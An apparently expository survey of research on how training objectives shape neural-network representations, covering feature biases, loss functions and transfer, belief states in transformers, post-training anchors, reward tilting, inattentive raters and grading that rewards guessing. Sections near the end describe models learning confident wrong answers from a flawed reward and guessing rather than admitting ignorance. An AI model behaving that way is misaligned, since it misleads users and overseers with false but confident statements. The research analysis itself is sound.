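In those experiments the features competed to predict one label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. A network again received 32 binary inputs and had to output the value of one input (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). It learned both perfectly and stayed accurate on new data.

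The last hidden layer still represented the easy and hard features very unequally. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the layer's activity each feature's value could predict, and the easy feature predicted far more. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature.

Learning order explains part of this gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each leaving different intermediate results in the layer. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared.

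Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less of the variation in the layer's activity than equally difficult features present in half. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature that is usually absent varies less than one present half the time. If both features shifted the layer's activity by the same amount, the rarer one would account for 36% as much variation as the more common one.

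These biases have exceptions. ResNets trained to name the colour, shape and texture of a single object represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. In the simpler networks, training with Adam and moderate dropout eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

#### Variation is not use

The network's outputs depend on the hard feature, even though activity in the hidden layer varies little with it. Lampinen and colleagues also shifted the layer's activity along the direction associated with the hard feature, which reversed the network's answer about that feature for every example without changing its answers about the easy one. The shift needed was smaller than the one that reversed the easy answers, so a small change in activity along this low-variation direction had a large effect.

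Researchers often simplify a hidden layer by keeping only its top principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most. In one network, the first two components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. A researcher who looked at only the first two would see two tidy clusters and might conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

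Variation does affect which features a new classifier uses when it is trained on the layer. Lampinen and colleagues froze some of these networks and trained new classifiers on their hidden representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. A classifier can therefore make little use of a feature that is fully present in the layer.

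### How the training loss affects reuse

Engineers often train a network on a large collection of photographs and then reuse it for another task. They can freeze the hidden layers and train only a new last layer, or fine-tune the network by continuing to train all its layers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested whether the original training objective affects how well a network can be reused. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine objectives on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then reused the networks on eight other image collections.

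The table gives results for six of the objectives. Softmax is ordinary cross-entropy. Label smoothing mixes each correct label with a little of every other class. Sigmoid treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The logit penalty penalises large scores, much like spectral decoupling. Cosine softmax uses only the directions of the features and weights, not their lengths.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen layers | Pets, frozen layers | Cars, fine-tuned | Average of all eight, fine-tuned |
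|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 91.4% | 85.6% |

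Softmax had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, but its frozen features were the best or close to the best on nearly every other dataset. On the car photographs, softmax beat squared error by 45 percentage points when the layers were frozen, but fine-tuning removed the gap.

Class separation helps explain the frozen results. For each pair of images, Kornblith and colleagues measured the angle between their features in the last hidden layer, using a distance $d$ equal to 1 minus the cosine. They defined separation as

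$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average } d \text{ within classes}}{\text{average } d \text{ overall}}.$$

A separation near 1 means that all the images in a class have nearly the same features. This is ideal for identifying the class, but it erases differences within the class that another task may need. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between separation and average accuracy with frozen layers was −0.93.

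The nine objectives differ from one another in many ways. A second experiment is more convincing because Kornblith and colleagues varied only one setting of the cosine softmax loss, its temperature.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.63 | 38.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% |

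A short calculation suggests why. The network computes each class's score by dividing a cosine by the temperature. To give the right class a probability of 99% when the other 999 are tied, its score must be 11.5 higher than theirs. At a temperature of 0.01, the cosines need to differ by only 0.115, so the features of images in the same class can still vary considerably. At 0.08, the cosines must differ by 0.92, so the features of every image have to point almost exactly in the direction for its class.

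Greater separation can help when the new task uses the same classes as the training data. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new last layer to recognise the original 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, the networks with greater separation did better than those trained with softmax. Most of the alternative losses also did slightly better than softmax on the pet photographs, where 25 of the 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. The features had become specialised for the classes in the training data.

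#### Which layers change

Kornblith and colleagues also compared the networks layer by layer, measuring whether the same pairs of images had similar representations in both layers. Most layers were similar whichever loss was used in training. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th block of layers onward, in the last third of the network. In the last hidden layer, 93% of activity values were nonzero in networks trained with softmax, compared with less than 25% in those trained with cosine softmax or squared error.

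This fits the fine-tuning results. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so if the losses mainly affect those layers, the original loss should make little difference afterward. However, the similarity measure gives most weight to the features that vary most, a weakness that Lampinen and colleagues identified. Early layers could therefore differ in faint but useful features without the measure showing it. The small differences after fine-tuning suggest that any such features did not matter much for these eight tasks.

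The experiments cover only supervised image classification with moderately sized networks. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with a second network design and found a similar pattern on chest X-rays. They caution that a much larger training set might share more classes with later tasks, so separation would hurt performance on those tasks less.

### Does "value against cost" explain the results?

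Features that share dimensions follow the economic rule for dividing a scarce resource, so each gets capacity until a little more would bring the same benefit for any of them. Nobody sets that level of benefit, but small trained networks roughly follow the rule. The narrow linear network that keeps its strongest patterns also behaves like a learner with a fixed amount of capacity.

Gradient starvation partly fits the idea that learners leave out information when keeping it is penalized. Once a network can identify every ill patient from one sign, a second sign that always agrees with it adds no information, so a learner penalized for the information it keeps would ignore the second sign. The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues includes an explicit penalty on parameters. A strong feature needs smaller weights to produce the same log odds, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. But the example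 of the two signs had no penalty, and the network still made little use of the faint sign because the gradient faded before the faint sign's weight had grown.

Networks also seem to be responding to cost when they favour an easy feature over a more accurate one. Hermann and Lampinen measured that cost by how easily a decoder could read each feature before training, and this predicted which feature the network would favour. Because the measure did not depend on what the trained network did, it is better evidence for a cost than a pseudo-cost fitted to the same behaviour it is supposed to explain.

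Their result on redundant features is harder to explain by the cost of information. The untrained network already carried some information about shape, and shape predicted the label perfectly, yet training reduced that information in some layers. If only acquiring information is costly, a learner has no reason to discard what it already has. The cost would have to apply to keeping information as well.

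Explaining the order in which a network learns distinctions requires an account of optimisation. To an economist studying the two linear networks at time 2, telling a canary from a salmon would seem to have a very high information cost for the network with a hidden layer and a fairly low one for the other. A cost model can describe this difference by giving each design and each stopping time its own cost, but the equations for gradient descent predict it without that adjustment.

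Lampinen and colleagues produced networks that gave the same answers but had different hidden features, depending on which feature they had learned first. A cost that depends only on what a network has learned cannot account for this effect of training order. A cost of moving the parameters away from their starting values might, but it would describe the path of training more than the difficulty of the information.

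Networks trained with different losses may reach the same final accuracy but keep different features in their hidden layers. Rational inattention implies that a network trained to name 1,000 classes should not encode differences within a class. Softmax networks keep many of these differences anyway, probably because ordinary cross-entropy does little to remove them. Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.05 to 0.08 removed more of them and left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but cut accuracy on cars by 13 percentage points. An economist who inferred information costs from ImageNet accuracy alone would infer the same costs for both networks.

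## Training objectives and representations in language models

An image classifier needs only the distinctions that separate its classes. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a detail that doesn't affect the next token can still matter ten tokens later. In pretraining, engineers train the model on a large collection of text. They then adjust it in post-training to follow instructions or give answers that people prefer. Pretraining rewards a very wide range of distinctions, and post-training often rewards far fewer.

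### What next-token prediction rewards

The pretraining loss adds up the logarithmic loss at every position in the text:

$$-\sum_t \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Two pasts are interchangeable under this loss only if each possible continuation has the same probability after either one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: 0, 1, and then 0 or 1 at random. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees two tokens.

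| Tokens seen | Next token | Token after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | Always 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 if the next token was 0, otherwise either |

A network that merged these two pasts would predict the next token just as well. On the token after that, its average loss would be 0.63 nats instead of 0.17, even after seeing the token in between.

The source in this example is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If the belief is $b$ and the next token is $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

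$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(x, s' \mid s)}{\sum_{s,r} b(s)\,P(x, r \mid s)}.$$

To reach the lowest possible loss, a network that reads one token at a time and carries only a summary forward has to keep everything in the past that affects the future. Shai and colleagues cite a proof of this for recurrent networks, which work that way. The claim is still a hypothesis to test for transformers, the design behind current language models, because a transformer can access every earlier token and recompute what it needs.

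### Looking for belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers fitted a linear map from this list (64 numbers long in their first experiment) to the correct belief state. For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the map recovered the same pattern from the network's activity. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern disappeared.

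The next-token probabilities of that source already determine the belief, so it cannot be used to test whether the network keeps more than it needs for the next token. A second source emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between belief states in the network's activity closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens.

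Shai and colleagues found the whole pattern only when they combined the activity of all the layers. The last layer only has to produce the next token's probabilities, so it can drop other information.

Much larger models show similar patterns for sources that appear only in the prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of about 2 to 9 billion parameters on streams of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map from the models' activations recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more information about the belief states than the true next-token probabilities did.

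Balcells and colleagues also changed the activity to match a different belief. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. They could not establish whether the extra information, which is not needed to predict the next token, affects later predictions. Some of the high $R^2$ values have a simpler explanation. For most sources, the linear map did surprisingly well even on letters drawn independently or from a source that remembers only one letter, probably because a few belief probabilities are easy to fit from thousands of numbers.

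### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A linear map shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it on a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining networks on small artificial datasets and examining how they generalised, a method they call an inductive bias probe.

In its simplest form, the researcher assigns 0 or 1 at random to every state of the world, such as every Othello position. The researcher then fine-tunes the network on a few examples and records its prediction $\hat m(x)$ for other inputs $x$. After many repetitions, two probabilities summarise the result:

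$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big), \qquad P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big).$$

A network that generalises by state should score well on both. One that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law. The formula also varied depending on which solar systems they examined. In Othello and in a simpler task about moving along a line of positions, networks tended to generalise as if different states with the same legal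 next moves were the same state.

The orbit network's training arguably gave it little reason to represent force, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit. This is a fair objection to judging the size of the forces, but a missing mass would make all the forces on one planet too large or too small by the same factor, which could not produce a formula unlike Newton's. The other quantities in Newton's formula, the direction and distance of the sun, follow directly from the positions in the input.

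A stronger reply is that the networks had the right features but fine-tuning made little use of them, as happened with the new classifiers in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. The Othello result is compatible with this, because next-token training rewards a network for telling apart two boards that have the same legal moves but lead to different games, while fine-tuning on a few examples may still rely on the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues argue that behaviour on new tasks is what matters in practice, and they found that networks with better scores on their probe also did better when fine-tuned on tasks that depend on the state. Their experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee useful generalisation, but weaker evidence that the networks lacked the information.

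### What reward training leaves behind

Post-training also raises the question of what happens to a model's representation of distinctions that the new objective ignores. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a source whose six tokens form three classes of two variants each. One hidden variable with three states influences the class, and another with three states influences the variant. The network must track both to predict the stream. During post-training, queries appear at random points. The network answers each with a token and receives a reward of 1 if the token's class matches the first hidden variable, regardless of the variant.

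Some information about the variant helps predict the next token, and some helps predict only later ones. The source emits one of two variants, depending on a variable with three states. In the first state it nearly always emits one variant, in the second it nearly always emits the other, and in the third it emits each equally often. Certainty about the third state therefore gives the same odds for the next token as an even split between the first two, but different odds for later tokens.

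Li and colleagues pretrained transformers with four layers, each 128 units wide, until their loss was within 0.0005 nats of the minimum. They then post-trained them for 5,000 steps with several common methods. For each network, they measured how well a linear map could recover information about the variant, how much the answer changed when only past variants changed, and how much of the variation in activity that information accounted for. A distinction is erased if it is no longer recoverable. It is rerouted if it is recoverable but no longer affects the answer, and rescaled if it is recoverable and still used but accounts for less of the activity.

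#### The anchor

Much depends on whether post-training includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. With an anchor of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the pretrained model's probabilities and $r$ is the expected reward. This is the choice rule of a rationally inattentive learner, with the pretrained model's probabilities in place of the learner's habits. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same factor. A pretrained model that favoured one variant by 3 to 1 should still favour it by 3 to 1 afterwards, at any value of $\beta$. The anchored policy must therefore go on using whatever information set those odds.

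Supervised fine-tuning has no such term. It trains the network to copy a demonstrator, who in this experiment always names the same variant of the correct class. The network can copy those answers without using any information about the variant.

The table gives each measure as a percentage of its value before post-training. Ranges cover several related methods.

| Post-training | Recoverable, affects next token | Recoverable, affects only later tokens | Effect on the answer | Share of activity |
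|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with a strong anchor ($\beta = 1$) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Reward with a weak anchor ($\beta = 0.04$) | 98–100% | 85–92% | 78–92% | 13–18% |
| Reward without an anchor | 97% | 77–81% | 53–67% | 7–10% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96–98% | 59–75% | 15–22% | 3–13% |
| Supervised, 50,000 steps with a heavy penalty on parameters | 90% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.2% |

The networks in the first and fourth rows can earn almost the same reward (0.691 and 0.693), so the reward does not show whether a network still uses the variant. Only the last row, where the penalty was deliberately extreme, shows true erasure, and only of information that is needed neither to earn the reward nor to predict the next token.

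The share of a network's activity that carries a piece of information is a poor guide to whether the network has lost that information. Li and colleagues shrank the relevant activity in a trained network to a tenth of its size and made the weights that read it ten times larger. The network's answers and the recoverable information stayed the same. A linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights can miss information carried by such small activity. In one test, a penalised map recovered the information with an $R^2$ of only 0.14, compared with 0.95 for an unpenalised map.

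#### Slower to relearn

Shrinking a distinction still makes it harder to reuse. Li and colleagues froze each network, trained a new linear output on a task that depended on the variant, and counted the training steps needed to reach 95% of the attainable reward.

| Starting network | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 154–244 |
| Reward with an anchor | 233–432 |
| Reward without an anchor | 943–1,932, or more than 2,000 |
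| Supervised fine-tuning | More than 2,000 |

If the activity that carries a feature shrinks to a tenth, plain gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps to learn to use the feature, because the new weight must be ten times as large and its gradient is a tenth as strong. Once the variation in activity that encoded the variant had shrunk by a factor of 200, the network was no better a starting point than an untrained one, although a linear map could still recover the information with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

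Retraining all the layers removes most of the difficulty. Only two kinds of post-trained network then learned more slowly than networks trained from scratch, and the kind that had trained under the extreme penalty was much slower than the other.

#### The same test in language models

Li and colleagues compared three pairs of released Qwen models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Belief states remained almost as recoverable as before, with the peak $R^2$ changing by at most 0.05. Activity in the later layers became concentrated in fewer directions, but information that mattered only for later tokens took up a larger share of that activity.

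They also gave two of the pretrained models the six-token task, using letters in a prompt. With an anchor, the odds between equally rewarded letters moved away from the pretrained odds and then returned to them, as in the small transformers. Without an anchor, the small transformers had ended up with nearly the same favoured variant in each class, whatever their history, but the language models exaggerated their original preferences by a factor of ten to twenty. Information about the variant stayed fully recoverable, as it had in the small transformers, and its share of the activity rose. Li and colleagues do not know why preferences in the two kinds of model moved in opposite directions.

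### Tilting towards one goal

Training on human feedback usually has two steps. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict people's preferences. They then train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to its pretrained probabilities. Gans points out that the formula above describes the resulting distribution of answers. Training shifts probability towards answers with a high reward, and a smaller $\beta$ shifts it further.

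He shows that tilting raises average quality at any $\beta$ if the reward measures true quality and the goal never changes, because tilting raises the odds of every better answer relative to every worse one. His separation theorem does not cover this case, because it compares sets of beliefs with the same average, and tilting changes the average.

The problem arises when people want different things from the same model. Suppose a pretrained model gives three answers to a medical question equally often. The short answer scores 1 for clarity and 0.2 for completeness, the long one scores 0.2 and 1, and the medium one scores 0.7 on both. Engineers train the model on a reward that puts 80% of the weight on clarity, but a specialist who later uses it puts 80% on completeness.

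| $\beta$ | How often the model gives the short answer | Average score, training goal | Average score, specialist's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 33% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Picking the best of the three answers for each goal would score 0.84 both times. Gans proves that when the best answers for the two goals differ and $\beta$ is small enough, the tilted model does worse on average than picking answers this way. He calls this gap a capability tax.

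The comparison is somewhat uneven because the user of the pretrained model can choose among all the answers, while the user of the tilted model has to accept a random one. The tilted model can still produce the long answer, but rarely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the specialist would need about 350 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it, compared with 6 for the pretrained model. Tilting therefore makes some answers harder to find without removing what the model needs to write them. Gans accepts that picking among many samples also takes resources, and recommends building the goal into training when users lack them. If goals are likely to change, he favours a larger $\beta$ or a separate program that selects among the model's answers.

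The reward may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a pretrained model gives a correct but plain answer 80% of the time and a confident wrong one otherwise, and the reward is 0.4 for the plain answer and 0.6 for the confident one. After training, the model is right 77% of the time at $\beta = 1$ but only 35% at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Raters who do not check everything

Such a reward can come from people who sincerely want correct answers. Checking a claim takes effort, and a rater who is paid by the comparison may judge by tone and length instead. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, applies rational inattention to the people who supply the feedback. If $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful study, the log odds of choosing the first answer are

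$$\eta + m\Delta.$$

Here $m$ measures how much attention raters give the comparison, and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. Xing takes the formula's form from the choice rule for a learner with a mutual-information cost, but assumes it holds for raters and does not derive it in full.

Suppose $\eta$ is zero and raters choose the better answer 55% of the time, so that $m\Delta = 0.2$. The answers could be nearly equal, with $\Delta = 0.2$ and $m = 1$, or one could be far better, with $\Delta = 4$, but for a reason that few raters notice, so that $m = 0.05$. Xing calls the first comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden. The standard reward model assumes that raters attend equally well to every comparison, so it assigns a small difference in both cases. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the 55% more precisely but could not separate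 the two explanations. If raters never check something, $m$ is zero and their choices carry no information about it.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose the true qualities of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | True difference | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

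The standard model gives each answer a single score and sets the log odds that one answer is preferred to another equal to the difference between their scores. No three scores fit this table exactly. The best fit is 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its advantage over C is obvious, while its flaws relative to A are hard to see. If a language model was equally likely to give A or B before, tilting it with these scores at $\beta = 0.1$ would make it give B more than three times as often as A.

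Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone ($p = 0.008$). When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to $p = 0.06$. The effect is small, and inattention is only one possible cause. The votes come from different people asking different questions, and mixing them can produce the same pattern.

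A second dataset suggests a partial remedy. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits), but response time gave more (0.035 bits), since people were slower when the difference was small. Companies that collect feedback could also record response times. This would help only if raters spend longer on answers that are hard to judge, and a rater who never looks for a hidden flaw may decide quickly.

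The reward does not depend on distinctions that raters don't check, which makes these distinctions like the variants in the experiments by Li and colleagues. If a pretrained model is more likely to give the true answer than a false one that looks equally good, a model anchored to it should keep those odds. Raters' habits, such as favouring confident answers, are more dangerous than gaps in their checking because the resulting reward pushes the model away from those odds.

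### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also mislead people because of how it turns beliefs into answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Suppose two models, given the same 100 questions, each know 60 of the answers and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that always guesses gets 64 right on average and makes 36 false statements. The model that admits ignorance gets 60 right and makes no false statements, yet it gets the lower grade. The guessing model's false statements are a problem of choosing, in the first section's terms, because it has learned as much as the other model. An engineer who could read its probabilities could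 make it behave like the other model by withholding the 40 doubtful answers.

Subtracting $c$ points for a wrong answer discourages guessing, because answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, or 75% when $c = 3$. But training a model on this score, rather than only grading with it, can weaken learning. Under right-or-wrong grading, raising the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 50% raises the expected score by 0.2. With $c = 3$, the model scores best by saying "I don't know" at both levels, so the improvement doesn't raise its expected score. A model that has learned to decline a question also stops producing answers that training could reward.

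A fixed penalty, like class weights, also builds in one view of how bad an error is. Developers can avoid both problems by asking the model for an answer and a probability and scoring the probability with a proper loss, provided people can use the probabilities well.

### From small models to the largest ones

None of these experiments tested the largest models of 2026. The networks that Shai and colleagues trained had more than enough dimensions to represent every belief state, because their sources had at most five hidden states. Ordinary text depends on so many facts that its belief states would need more dimensions than any residual stream has. A large model must therefore compress them, and the small experiments cannot show which distinctions it loses.

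Balcells and colleagues tested far bigger models, but still used artificial streams of letters. The model with the fewest effective parameters did worst. On 6 of the 10 sources in one family, it predicted no better than a rule that uses only the latest letter. This could mean that belief states become clearer with model size, although the models also differ in design and training data.

The orbit network was trained only on orbits. A large language model's training text includes Newton's laws, so the model might calculate a force correctly without inferring the law from examples. That would make it more useful than the orbit network, but would provide little evidence about what a model can learn from prediction alone.

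The formula for tilting does not depend on a model's size, but it assumes that training reaches the best policy. Li and colleagues tested it on single-token answers, while real post-training rewards long ones. They note that most current training recipes set the anchor to zero, the setting in which their small and larger models behaved differently. They measured the slowdown in relearning in only the small networks. To measure it in a larger open model, researchers could freeze the versions from before and after post-training and time how long each takes to learn a task that the reward ignored.
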